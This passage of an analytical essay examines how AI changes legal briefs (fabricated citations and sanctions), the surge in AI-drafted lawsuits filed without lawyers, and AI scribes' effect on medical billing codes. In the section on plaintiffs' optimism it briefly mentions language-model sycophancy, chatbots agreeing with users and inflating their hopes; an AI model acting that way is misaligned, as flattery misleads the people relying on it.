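Still, the penalties may not have done much. Of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, Vaquill found that 158 listed a sum of money, with a median of $3,000, and 116 listed a professional sanction. For a lawyer who saves several days of work on each brief and expects to get caught rarely, if ever, $3,000 is not much of a threat. Pfefferkorn found five lawyers who appeared in more than one case, including one whom judges called out in four cases within 30 days. But lawyers who believe the citations are real don't weigh the fine at all, so for them a warning from a colleague might do as much good as a larger penalty.

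Courts also base the size of the penalty partly on what the lawyer does afterward. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 in February 2026 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. In June another appeals court fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practicing before it for six months, and it also noted that disclosure and an apology might have reduced the penalty. This gives lawyers a strong reason to own up, which saves everyone time, but a weaker reason to read the cases before citing them, since apologizing takes less work.

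The leveling-off since January 2026 coincided with both harsher sanctions and better AI tools, and some judges may also have tired of writing opinions about fabricated citations. The counts are not enough to tell these explanations apart. A better test would be to check every citation in a random sample of briefs filed before and after a large local sanction, whether or not anyone had complained about them.

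Some courts now require a certificate in addition to a signature. The law firm Ropes & Gray reports that since December 2024 the federal court in Nebraska has required each brief to state either that no generative AI was used or that a person verified all the generated text and citations. In May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court changed its rules so that filers must verify in their filings that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that decided *Fletcher*, considered a certification rule but declined to adopt one.

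Certificates have the same weakness as signatures, because a careless lawyer can provide one as easily as a careful lawyer can. Pfefferkorn expects some lawyers to certify that they understand the risk and then file a bad brief anyway. A certificate may still remind a hurried lawyer to check, and it makes it harder to claim ignorance later. Florida's wording is more useful than the other because it applies however the lawyer wrote the brief and covers whether citations are accurate as well as whether they exist.

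### Is the invented case a temporary tell?

A judge can easily catch an invented case, because a search for it returns nothing. When the cases are real, a judge who suspects that a lawyer hasn't read them ordinarily has to read them to find out. Better AI that cites only real cases could therefore make the problem look smaller than it is, since lawyers could still file its output unread and judges would have no quick way of knowing.

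Tools have improved since *Mata*, though not steadily. One study found that legal research products that search a database before answering still gave false information 17 to 33 percent of the time, but it tested products from 2024, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest. A newer comparison from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, reports that the rate of false legal citations has not fallen consistently from one OpenAI GPT model to the next. Newer models also cite more cases per document, and less familiar ones, which take longer to check. The problem extends to products made for lawyers. In April 2026 the Sixth Circuit dealt with a filing by a lawyer who had used CoCounsel, an AI tool from the legal publisher that runs Westlaw.

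Several judges have noticed a change in the errors they see. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit wrote that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law "attributed to real cases" (quoted in Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). The Nebraska brief fits this pattern, since only four of its 20 faulty authorities were invented cases. In *Williams v. Honl*, an Oregon appeal from April 2026, the court also found made-up quotations and legal propositions credited to existing cases. In *Fivehouse*, the government lawyer cited pages 295 and 296 of a real opinion for a rule about evidence, but the opinion ends on page 295 and does not contain the rule.

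Charlotin's categories allow a rough check on these impressions. He tags the false material in each decision as fabricated, falsely quoted or misrepresented, and one decision can have several tags. Of the 50 decisions dated January 9 to 23, 2026 that the database listed late that month, 47 involved something fabricated, nearly always a case. In 26 of those, fabrication was the only fault. Misrepresentation appeared in 17 of the 50 decisions and false quotation in 10. Invented cases were therefore still by far the most common fault in January 2026, and the shift that the Fifth Circuit described a few weeks later is hard to see in these decisions.

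But the database would probably miss much of such a shift. A decision qualifies only if the court finds or implies that AI was responsible, and the usual sign of AI is an invented case. Lawyers misread and overstated real cases long before ChatGPT, so a judge who finds a misrepresented precedent has little reason to suspect AI. Many of the misrepresentations on the list may be there only because an invented case in the same brief made someone look more closely. If invented cases became rare, the count would fall partly because courts had lost this clue. Two weeks of decisions are also too few to reveal a trend.

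An unread case can stay in a filing even after someone complains about it. In the correction Brinsa describes, the lawyer was told that quotations in the filing did not exist, and removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases in place. Software that checks whether a case exists would not have flagged either version.

Better models may also describe real cases correctly, and then citing a case without reading it does less harm, because the judge still gets the right law. But reading precedents also helps lawyers find the ones that hurt their client's case, and they must tell the court about binding decisions that go directly against their client. A lawyer who asks an AI tool only for supporting cases may never learn of a decision that settles the matter the other way.

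## Lawsuits filed without a lawyer

Charlotin's database has more US entries for people without lawyers than for lawyers, but AI has changed these people's ability to sue as well as the quality of their citations. Lawyers could always write a brief, but many other people could not write the document that starts a lawsuit, and they often gave up if they could not find or afford a lawyer.

### What a federal complaint requires

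A civil case in a US federal court begins with a complaint. According to Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, the complaint must state why the court has the power to hear the case, what legal theory the claim rests on and what facts support it. In a case between private parties, the court usually has that power only if the claim is under federal law or if the dispute is between people from different states and involves more than $75,000. The facts must also make the claim plausible, while most state courts require only that a complaint tell the other side what the dispute is about. Filing in federal court costs $405, about double the median fee in state courts.

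Someone who lost a job and suspects discrimination may know all the facts but not know which statute applies or which facts a judge will look for. Judges have to read self-represented litigants' papers charitably, and the federal courts publish fill-in complaint forms for common kinds of cases. Even so, for about two decades only around 11 percent of federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases, had a self-represented party.

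### The rise since 2023

Shah and Levy examined records of more than 4.5 million federal civil cases filed since fiscal 2005, again leaving out prisoners' cases. Federal fiscal years end on September 30.

| Fiscal year | Self-represented cases | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2022 (yearly average) | 23,210 | about 11% |
| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4% |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% |

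Nearly all the growth came from plaintiffs. Cases with a self-represented plaintiff rose from an average of 19,705 a year in 2015–2022 to 39,167 in 2025, while cases with only a self-represented defendant became slightly less common. The number of cases in which both sides had lawyers did not fall, so most of the new cases are probably ones that nobody would have filed before. But some plaintiffs may have dropped their lawyers while others hired one, which would also keep that number from falling.

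If drafting was the barrier, self-representation should have grown most in cases where drafting is most of the work. Shah and Levy divided case types by how often people had handled them without a lawyer before 2022. The self-represented share rose sharply in the group where this was common, which includes civil rights, foreclosure and consumer credit cases, and barely changed in the other, which includes patent and product liability cases. Before AI, 63 percent of cases in the first group, and none in the second, were of types for which the federal courts publish a complaint form.

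They also ran 200 complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026 through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022. The share then rose every year, from 1 percent in 2023 to 18 percent in early 2026. With only 200 complaints a year, the true figure for 2026 could be between about 13 and 24 percent. The sample includes both lawyers' complaints and self-filed ones, but too few of the latter, because it came from a public archive that relies on uploads from users, many of them lawyers and journalists. If people without lawyers use AI more than lawyers do, 18 percent is too low for complaints in general.

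The figures may be higher in state courts, which handle most American lawsuits. In November 2026, KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reported on a Stanford study of Santa Clara and San Francisco counties in California. More than a third of the civil suits filed there in 2026, excluding debt collection, showed signs of AI writing. This is evidence that people use AI to write complaints, but it doesn't show that AI caused them to sue. Stanford's own account is titled *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses, but Proving It Is Another Matter*.

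### Is AI the cause?

Everyone got access to ChatGPT at the same time, so researchers have no group without access to compare with. Shah and Levy call their results descriptive for this reason. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that they still claimed more than their data support and ignored the economy and politics.

American household debt reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and more lower-income borrowers fell behind on their payments. People in financial trouble have more legal problems and less money for lawyers. The types of cases that grew most, such as foreclosure and consumer debt, tend to involve poorer people, while patent owners can usually pay a lawyer. The reply adds that self-represented filings also rose after the 2008 financial crisis, before people had chatbots to help them. In 2025 the federal government also pulled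 back from enforcing the law on people's behalf. By October the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dismissed or rolled back 42 enforcement actions, and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had frozen new litigation. People whom these agencies might once have helped may now be suing on their own.

In Law360's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts accepts that people are using AI to write filings, but says no one has shown that it is "driving litigation that otherwise would not have come to court". Tashea's wording is close enough to the Georgetown reply's that the two should probably count as one objection.

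Hardship alone probably doesn't explain a rise this large. Georgetown Law says self-represented filings grew 42 percent between 2008 and 2012, while Law360, citing federal court data, reports a rise of nearly 13 percent from 2007 to 2013. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, found growth of 86 percent in three years, from fiscal 2022 to 2025. People who fall behind on debts also tend to be defendants, but the growth was among plaintiffs. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs who got the filing fee waived because they could not afford it fell from 42 percent before ChatGPT to 36 percent after. The number with waivers still rose, by roughly 30 percent on Cohen-Sasson's figures, but the number of better-off plaintiffs rose faster.

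The political explanation is harder to dismiss. Self-represented filings had already grown 15 percent in the year to September 2024, before the change of administration, but they grew 32 percent the following year. ChatGPT's weekly users also grew fastest in that second year, from about 150 million to 490 million by Zhang and colleagues' estimates, so the timing fits both explanations.

Zhang and colleagues used prisoners' cases as a comparison to narrow down the possible causes. Prisoners sue in the same districts, before the same judges, but presumably have much less access to chatbots. By fiscal 2025, the self-represented share of other cases had risen 6.6 percentage points relative to prisoners' cases, or 5.7 points after an adjustment for an earlier trend. The rise is therefore unlikely to come from something that affects both groups similarly, such as a change in how courts record cases.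 The comparison does not rule out debt or weaker federal enforcement, which would affect the two groups differently. Prisoners already represented themselves in about 90 percent of their cases, so their share had little room to rise, but the gap remains when the researchers compare odds instead of percentages.

The researchers also compare these lawsuits with small claims in California, where lawyers may not appear and a claim fits on a one-page form. AI saves people little work there, and filings have not risen. If hardship were the main reason more people sue without a lawyer, small claims would probably have risen too. Household spending on legal services was also 12 percent above its pre-pandemic trend in 2025, so people do not seem to have abandoned lawyers in large numbers. The researchers draw no firm conclusion about the cause. All three work for micro1, a company that publishes tests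 of legal AI, but these findings do not depend on those tests.

AI is probably the main cause of the rise, since no other explanation accounts as well for both its size and the kinds of cases involved, though some of the jump in 2025 may be due to federal agencies pulling back.

Georgetown Law also objects to the use of a detector. The study that Shah and Levy cite for Pangram's accuracy did not test it on legal writing, and detectors wrongly flag people who write in a second language more often than others. The single false alarm in 800 older complaints answers the first objection well, because those complaints were legal writing, but it answers the second less well. The reply describes the whole sample as self-filed, but lawyers wrote many of the complaints, so the test provides little evidence about self-represented people with limited English. Detectors also miss AI text that someone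 has reworded, which would make the 18 percent too low.

### More citations and more dismissals

Cohen-Sasson also studied how AI-written complaints fare. The study covers 12,842 self-filed complaints from fiscal 2018 to 2025, in civil rights cases and a mixed category of claims under other federal statutes. Cohen-Sasson scored each complaint on three features common in AI text: sentences of similar length, a high density of words that chatbots favor, and a varied vocabulary. Rather than use a commercial detector, Cohen-Sasson flagged complaints whose average rank on the three features was high enough. Some complaints from before ChatGPT also pass that threshold, so the flagged group includes some written without AI. Among complaints not written on a court form, the flagged share rose by 13.9 percentage points after ChatGPT came out. The three features also began to appear in the same complaints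 much more often than chance would predict, which suggests a common source.

The comparison below covers complaints filed after ChatGPT's release and not written on a court form.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Plaintiff's first appearance in the sample | 79.4% | 70.2% |
| Dismissed by the court | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
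| Plaintiff won, where a judgment clearly favored one side | 3 of 47 | 28 of 333 |

Flagged complaints looked more professional but did worse. The figures for first appearances suggest that flagged complaints do not come mainly from people who sue repeatedly, though a plaintiff who is new to the sample may have sued elsewhere. Plaintiffs won too few cases to show whether AI affects the chance of winning.

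Part of the gap in dismissals may come from timing. The last three rows cover only cases that have ended. Because AI use grew quickly, flagged complaints are more recent on average, and a recent case that has already ended must have ended fast. Courts often dismiss a bad case within months, while a good one can last for years. Cohen-Sasson acknowledges that many recent cases are still open and that their outcomes may change the results.

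Before AI, a self-filed complaint with many relevant citations suggested that the plaintiff had spent days on research or had help from someone who knew the law. A judge can no longer infer either. Cohen-Sasson's results are consistent with the idea that a formal appearance has stopped indicating merit, but they do not show that it did so before. Showing that would require checking whether complaints with more citations did better before ChatGPT. Galdin and Silbert ran this kind of test for tailored job proposals, but Cohen-Sasson's paper does not report one for complaints.

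### Weak drafting or weak cases?

AI might produce complaints that look good but leave out facts a judge needs. A chatbot can supply statutes and precedents, but it has only the facts the plaintiff thinks to mention, and federal judges dismiss complaints whose facts do not support a plausible claim. A plaintiff whose complaint is dismissed for this reason might have done better with a plainer complaint or a lawyer.

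But flagged complaints could also do worse even if AI improved every one of them, because cheaper drafting changes which cases people file. In Zhang and colleagues' model, a person who cannot afford a lawyer sues if the chance of winning multiplied by the amount at stake is at least the cost of preparing the case. Suppose preparing a case used to cost $3,000, including the fee, and AI reduces that to $600.

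| Claim | Chance of winning | Amount | Expected value | Sues at $3,000 | Sues at $600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong but small | 80% | $3,000 | $2,400 | no | yes |
| Weak but large | 5% | $100,000 | $5,000 | yes | yes |
| Weak and smaller | 5% | $20,000 | $1,000 | no | yes |

The higher cost of suing deterred people with strong small claims but not those with a long shot at $100,000. At a lower cost, strong small claims can be worth filing, but so can weak claims for $20,000. If those weak claims are much more common than the strong small ones, the average case gets worse, even though no individual complaint has become worse and some people with good claims can finally sue.

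Plaintiffs also have to estimate their own chances of winning, and chatbots may make them too optimistic. Language models tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. A lawyer might have advised someone with a 5 percent chance not to sue. Cohen-Sasson thinks the work of drafting and discouraging advice from lawyers both used to filter out weak cases, but the study cannot separate these explanations.

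### The claims that the old cost kept out

The argument for making lawsuits cheaper starts with strong claims for small amounts of money. Americans have no general right to a lawyer in civil cases, and a lawyer may cost more than the claim is worth. An article from the National Center for State Courts describes a hypothetical homeowner in Arkansas who paid a contractor $25,000 for a bathroom that was never built. If a lawyer costs too much, she can give up or sue on her own. In the article's test, a chatbot given her request wrote a decent petition that needed only minor changes. Writing it herself would have tested her legal knowledge and free time, which have little to do with whether the contractor owes her money.

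People without lawyers filed about 45 federal cases a year in Vermont before 2022 and more than 1,100 in fiscal 2024. Nearly all the growth came from immigrants asking a judge to order the immigration agency to decide applications it had delayed, some for two years or more. Applicants shared instructions online. In one guide, a person with no legal training describes drafting the papers with Microsoft's Copilot and then paying a lawyer $150 to review them. Shah and Levy consider these cases legitimate because each applicant had a pending application and a specific complaint about the delay. The facts are also simple, so drafting the papers was probably a large part of what had kept such people out of court.

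AI can also help when no lawyer will take a case. Nan Zhong, a software manager, believes that four universities that rejected his son discriminated against him. He told Law360 that he had approached about 80 lawyers and legal organizations before suing the universities. He and his son drafted the complaints with AI, and one of the suits has partly survived a motion to dismiss.

Cohen-Sasson adds that a hearing can be worth something even to a plaintiff who loses. If the number of cases doubles and the success rate stays the same, twice as many plaintiffs win.

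Easier drafting may not help some people with good claims. James Tyminski, a lawyer who defends businesses in Ohio, described a plaintiff who filed five or six very long versions of her complaint, apparently with AI's help. The court struck most of them and then dismissed the case. Tyminski thought that with a lawyer she "would have recovered something". Cohen-Sasson distinguishes access to drafting, which AI has widened, from access to a remedy, which AI may not have widened.

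### The effect on judges

Every case has a docket, the court's list of what the parties file and what the judge orders. By the second quarter of 2025, the total number of docket entries from the first 180 days of self-represented cases was 158 percent higher in the average federal court than before AI. Most of the increase came from the number of cases, which had grown by almost 90 percent, but entries per case also rose 38 percent, from 16.9 to 23.3.

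Some of these entries take a long time to handle. Judge Patrick Schiltz of Minnesota wrote in one dismissal that a litigant "cannot dump hundreds of pages of documents on a court" and expect it to sort through them. In *The Surge of Pro Se Plaintiffs* (2026), a lawyer who defends such cases describes complaints that are sophisticated enough to need a full response but so flawed that responding takes a lot of work. An obviously hopeless handwritten complaint took less time to answer.

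Georgetown Law objects to calling these litigants a burden, since they are using the only legal help they can afford. Cases with lawyers also have 23 percent more entries in their first 180 days than before, and Shah and Levy suspect that lawyers' use of AI is part of the reason. Georgetown Law also points to debt collectors, who file lawsuits in bulk in state courts and often win because the other side never responds. If they automate their filings, they could add far more work than individuals do. These are good reasons not to blame self-represented people for the whole increase. But judges have to deal with every motion, whoever filed it, and only Congress can add judges.

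So far the extra work has not visibly slowed the courts. About the same share of self-represented cases end within 180 days as before the pandemic. Judges and their staff may be working longer hours, or they may be giving each case less attention, which would hurt people with good claims, but we can't tell which from the docket data. The chief magistrate judge of Colorado's federal court predicts that its civil caseload will double in 2026 because of petitions from immigrants in detention as well as AI-assisted lawsuits (The Denver Focal, *Colorado Federal Court Braces for 7,000 Civil Filings*, 2026).

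### Are the added cases weaker?

Shah and Levy's data show little sign that self-represented cases fared worse after AI. Among those that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60 percent before AI and 63 percent after. Settlements rose from about 20 to 23 percent, clear losses fell from 19 to 13 percent, and clear wins stayed below 1 percent. The number of cases that ended this quickly doubled from about 2,000 to 4,000 a quarter, and settlements rose from about 390 to more than 900. If the kinds of case that people filed before AI kept settling at about 20 percent, then about a quarter of the added cases settled. Georgetown Law cites these figures as a sign that outcomes may be improving. However, a settlement does not prove that a claim was good, because a defendant may pay a small sum to avoid answering a long complaint.

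These results and Cohen-Sasson's can both be true. Flagged complaints made up about 18 percent of the finished cases in that comparison, so a dismissal rate 7.5 percentage points higher among them raises the overall rate by only about 1.3 points. A change that small would be hard to see in national totals.

To get better evidence, researchers would have to follow the cases from 2024 and 2025 until nearly all of them end, since the 180-day figures leave out the ones that last longest. They would also have to record why judges dismiss cases. A plaintiff who sued in the wrong court or missed a deadline may have had a good claim, unlike one who alleged nothing illegal. Lawyers could also rate the claims in a random sample of complaints from before and after ChatGPT's release, using plain summaries of the facts so that the writing style doesn't influence their ratings.

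An experiment could separate the effect of AI drafting from the effect of who decides to sue. A court's help center could offer an AI drafting tool to a random half of the people who come in with a grievance, then track who files and how their cases end. If more people in that half sued than in the other half, but a smaller share of their cases succeeded, the added cases would probably be weaker. To find out whether AI makes a complaint better or worse, the center could offer the tool at random to people who had already decided to sue.

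## Clinical notes and the bills they support

After a visit, a doctor in the United States writes a note that the next clinician relies on to treat the patient and that the insurer can request to check the bill. Neither was in the room, so both must judge from the note how much the doctor did. AI tools now write many of these notes, and insurers and hospitals disagree about whether rising bills reflect the care patients receive.

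### How a note sets the price of a visit

Doctors bill office visits under numbered codes, mainly 99202 to 99205 for new patients and 99212 to 99215 for established ones. The last digit gives the level, and higher levels pay more. Coding intensity is the share of visits or hospital stays billed under the codes for more complex, better-paid care.

Until 2021, the billing level depended heavily on how many items of history and examination the doctor recorded in the note. To bill level 4 for a new patient, a doctor had to record questions about at least ten body systems, a comprehensive examination and a moderately complex decision. A doctor who asked about ten systems but wrote down eight could claim only level 3.

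Since 2021, the billing level has depended on either the doctor's total time on the visit that day or the complexity of the medical decisions. Complexity is based on the problems the doctor addressed, the data they reviewed and the risk of the treatment. At least two of these three must reach a level before the doctor can bill it. Suppose a patient with well-controlled high blood pressure comes in to renew a prescription, and the doctor also spends two minutes on the patient's stable diabetes.

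| What the note records | Problems | Risk | Code | Approximate Medicare price, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure only | Low (one stable chronic illness) | Moderate (prescription drug) | 99213 | $90 |
| Blood pressure and diabetes | Moderate (two stable chronic illnesses) | Moderate (prescription drug) | 99214 | $125 |

The visit is the same in both rows, but a sentence about diabetes adds about $35 to the bill. That sentence justifies the higher code only if the doctor assessed the diabetes. Copying the word from a list of past diagnoses does not count.

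### Why detail counted as evidence

A detailed note used to be reasonable evidence of work. A doctor who had examined the patient could write the findings from memory, while one who had not would have to invent them and risk prosecution for fraud. But typing the note took honest doctors time too. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, say busy clinicians commonly leave out longstanding conditions or understate how complex a decision was. Their notes therefore support a lower billing code than the visit warranted.

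Electronic records had weakened the signal well before AI. A doctor can copy the last visit's note forward, or type a shortcut that inserts a paragraph describing a normal examination, whether or not the examination took place. In a Wisconsin trial of AI scribes, 56 of the 66 practitioners had already been using templates (Afshar and Baumann, 2026, *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*). Such text could also raise the bill until 2021, when the rules changed partly to stop rewarding it. A longer history no longer raises the billing level of an office visit, but an extra medical problem still can.

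### From recording to code

An AI scribe records the conversation between doctor and patient, often on the doctor's phone. Software turns the sound into a transcript, and a language model turns the transcript into a note with sections for the history, the examination and the plan. The doctor is supposed to correct the draft before signing it. A human coder then picks the billing codes, usually with suggestions from software. Some newer tools can assign the codes by themselves, according to *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), a briefing from GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

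*AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026) describes Abridge, a widely used AI scribe that drafts notes from a transcript of the session and from the patient's earlier notes and existing diagnoses. Using those earlier records could lead it to mention a condition that nobody discussed. A second model looks for statements that the transcript does not support, and it caught 97 percent of them in the company's own tests. Doctors can also compare the draft with the transcript. At the hospital network in the study, they kept the AI's note in about 29 percent of sessions and left 80 to 90 percent of the text in those notes unchanged. They may have changed so little because the drafts were good, or because they signed them without reading closely.

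Companies now market AI scribes partly as a way to raise revenue. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) reports that one company claims its product brings in an extra $13,000 per clinician each year.

### Do scribes raise the level of office visits?

Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* covers six large health systems that had announced they were using AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits coded at level 4 or 5 rose by 12 to 20 percentage points for new patients and by 7 to 12 points for established patients. At one system, the share for new patients reached 80 percent.

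Much of the rise at the six systems would probably have happened without AI. The company did not compare them with systems that had no scribes, and it says adoption picked up only in the last two years or so. The 2021 rule change also falls in the middle of the period. Coding was rising elsewhere too. Trilliant found that the share of visits billed as 99214 in physician offices generally grew from 38.5 percent in 2018 to 45 percent in 2023.

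*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,565 physicians at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) from January 2023 to April 2025 and compared the change in billing among the 698 who adopted a scribe with the change among the rest. Medicare prices services in relative value units, each worth about $32 in 2025. Adopters billed 1.81 more units a week, an increase of 5.8 percent according to UCSF, and saw 2.8 percent more patients. Roughly half of the extra billing therefore came from extra visits and half from higher billing per visit, which rose by 0.04 units, or about $1.30.

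The physicians chose whether to use a scribe, so adopters may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not measure. But billing in the two groups had followed similar trends before adoption. Insurers denied about the same share of claims as before. This is weak evidence that the codes were right, because insurers pay most claims without reading the note.

Aslim and colleagues found a larger effect when their network introduced Abridge in stages. Physicians did not know in advance when they would get access. With access, they saw five or six more patients a month and billed about three more visits at level 4 or 5. Their total output rose by about 35 work units a month from an average of 226.8, an increase of 15 percent, although the paper reports about 20 percent. Work units are the part of Medicare's price that covers the doctor's own labor. The extra visits explain only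 part of the increase, since even six visits at level 5, with 2.8 work units each, would add about 17.

The paper, which uses data from Abridge, concludes that the higher levels reflect care doctors actually delivered. That may be right, but it remains an assumption because the researchers did not check the codes against recordings.

Studies with a comparison group generally estimate less extra revenue. The UCSF result is about $250 a month per physician. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* reports $167 a month per clinician, from seeing more patients. By contrast, one health system gained $1,004 a month per provider, according to an October 2026 Peterson Health Technology Institute report summarized in *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026).

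Randomized trials could show whether scribes raise coding, but those done so far focused on doctors' time and well-being. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), researchers assigned 238 physicians to one of two scribes or to neither. One scribe cut the time spent on notes by 9.5 percent and the other made no clear difference. The Wisconsin researchers also asked professional coders to rate how well the diagnoses on the final bill matched the note. Notes written with AI scored 6.87 out of 10, and the others scored 5.94. This supports the hospitals' claim that AI makes coding more accurate, but the coders compared the bill with the note, not with the visit. If a scribe adds a problem that nobody discussed and the bill includes it, the note and the bill still match. The hospitals in both trials already have billing records for the doctors in each group, so they could compare visit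 levels without a new trial.

### Hospital stays and the anemia diagnosis

Hospitals usually receive a fixed sum for each stay. The sum depends mainly on the patient's principal diagnosis or procedure and often rises if the bill lists a complication as a secondary diagnosis. Coding software can search lab results and notes for such diagnoses, so it can raise the payment even when the care stays the same.

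Wennberg and colleagues looked for this in claims from April 2022 to March 2025. Complex stays rose from 46.8 to 59.8 percent of admissions in the tenth of hospitals where they increased most, and from 51.2 to 55.4 percent in the other hospitals. A gap was inevitable, since the researchers grouped the hospitals by the size of this increase. The evidence from maternity wards is more informative because it compares a diagnosis, anemia from blood loss, with a common treatment for it.

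| Maternity admissions, spring 2022 to early 2025 | Anemia diagnosis | Blood transfusion |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals where the diagnosis grew by more than 30% | 4.0% to 12.3% | 0.8% to 1.2% |
| Other hospitals | 7.9% to 8.2% | 1.1% to 1.1% |

The fast-growing hospitals started at about half the rate of the others, so they may have been missing real cases, but correcting that would have brought them only to about 8 percent, and they went well past it. Shawn Stack of the Healthcare Financial Management Association (HFMA) objects in its *Payer study* (2026) that doctors treat many cases with iron or just monitor them, so "the absence of a transfusion does not invalidate the diagnosis". His objection to using transfusions as the test is fair, but it does not explain why the diagnosis tripled at some hospitals and hardly changed at others.

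At one hospital system, the share of maternity admissions with a diagnosis of anemia after childbirth rose from 2.9 to 23.5 percent in two years. An insurer audited patients' charts there and found that fewer than 20 percent of the cases it checked met clinical criteria for the condition. That is the strongest evidence that some codes no longer reflected the patients' condition. However, the insurer chose one of the most extreme systems in the country. It also reported no audit of earlier charts, which could have shown how many real cases the hospital system used to miss.

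The national totals are less certain. Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher* estimates that aggressive coding with AI may be linked to about $2.3 billion of spending nationwide, with $663 million for hospital stays and $1.67 billion or more for outpatient care. For inpatient care, the researchers compared actual spending with what it would have been if the share of complex stays had remained at its 2022–2023 level, so the estimate also includes any increase with other causes. The trade publication DHInsights points out that the study does not identify which AI tools, if any, the hospitals used. Wennberg and colleagues infer a role for AI from the timing, surveys and companies' announcements. They also cite studies that found the same upward trend in hospital coding between 2012 and 2019, before these tools existed.

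In a newer analysis, the association puts the added cost to its member insurers at $942 million over two years, according to LaPointe's *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026) reports that about 70 percent of that cost came from secondary diagnoses. The association says a single lab value can be enough to suggest such a diagnosis, which makes these diagnoses easy for software to find.

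### Three explanations for the rise

Most of these analysts have some stake in the answer. Wennberg and colleagues, who suspect that billing codes have risen faster than the care provided, work with Blue Health Intelligence, the data partner of the Blue Cross insurers. Trilliant, which advises hospitals, insurers and drug companies, thinks doctors used to bill too little. The American Hospital Association, which represents the hospitals that receive the money, says patients are sicker. UCSF's researchers work for a university whose health system earns the extra revenue, and a private gift supported part of their study. The Wisconsin trial received money from the hospital and the National Institutes of Health but none from the scribe's maker.

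The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) cites a 5 percent rise in the case-mix index between 2019 and 2024 as evidence that patients are sicker. This index averages the payment weights of hospital stays, which depend on the diagnoses that hospitals code, so more aggressive coding would raise it even if patients' health stayed the same. The association also says that simpler care has moved out of hospitals, leaving them with more difficult cases. That shift could explain a gradual national rise, but not why anemia after childbirth tripled only at certain hospitals.

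Trilliant doubts that fraud explains its results, because unrelated health systems or their suppliers would have had to conspire. But if a few companies sell hospitals similar software designed to find every billable item, those hospitals could all start billing more without anyone conspiring or intending fraud.

A comparison of recordings with notes could separate the explanations for office visits.

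| Explanation | What the recordings would show |
|---|---|
| Doctors used to bill too little | The visit supports the higher code, and notes that doctors write themselves leave out things they did |
| Patients are sicker | The visit supports the higher code, and doctors deal with more or harder problems per visit than before |
| Notes have become detached from care | The note or the code includes things that nobody said or did |

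Dai and colleagues recommend random audits of this kind. A coder who hasn't seen the note could set the level of each visit from the recording, then compare it with the level on the bill. The sample should include visits where doctors write their own notes and a recorder runs only for the audit, to show how much doctors leave out of notes they write themselves. A recording misses silent parts of an examination and work done after the patient leaves, so auditors would sometimes have to ask the doctor. For anemia in maternity patients, they could use blood counts from before and after the hospital bought its software.

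Trilliant argues that scribes have made such checks easy because they leave a digital record of every visit. But the network that Aslim and colleagues studied keeps recordings for only 30 days, and GAO reports that some tools may not store them at all. If an insurer questions a bill three months later, the recording, which is the best evidence, may be gone.

No one has done these audits yet, but the maternity data suggest that notes at some hospitals no longer match the care given. For office visits, the increase at UCSF is small enough that past under-billing could explain all of it.

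### What happens when insurers downgrade the codes

Some insurers have already started to cut payments. In October 2025, Cigna began paying many level 4 and 5 claims at one level lower unless the documentation clearly supported the higher level, according to Dai and colleagues. Other insurers look for doctors who bill these levels unusually often. The average difference is about $50 a visit, according to Advisory Board (2026), a health care research company. The American Hospital Association complains that insurers often make these cuts automatically, without looking at the medical record, and reverse many of them when a doctor appeals.

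Suppose an insurer receives 100 claims for level 4, of which 80 are correct and 20 should have been level 3. At the Medicare prices above, downgrading them all to level 3 recovers $700 in overpayments but takes $2,800 from doctors who billed correctly. The insurer recovers more than it wrongly withholds only if over half of the claims are inflated. Doctors can send in their notes and appeal, but the staff time may cost as much as the $35 at stake, so many probably won't appeal.

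Automatic downgrading also weakens the reason to keep honest, detailed records. A doctor who carefully documents a level 4 visit is paid for level 3, while one who exaggerates it to level 5 is paid correctly for level 4. Much like employers on Freelancer.com, the insurer discounts everyone because it cannot cheaply tell who deserves it. Targeting only doctors with unusual billing spares most of the others, but it can penalize those whose patients really are sicker.

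Insurers can also lower their basic rates for all providers when they renegotiate contracts. Dai and colleagues warn that this would most hurt small practices and clinics that serve poorer patients, since they tend to adopt scribes later and would face the lower rates without having had the extra revenue.

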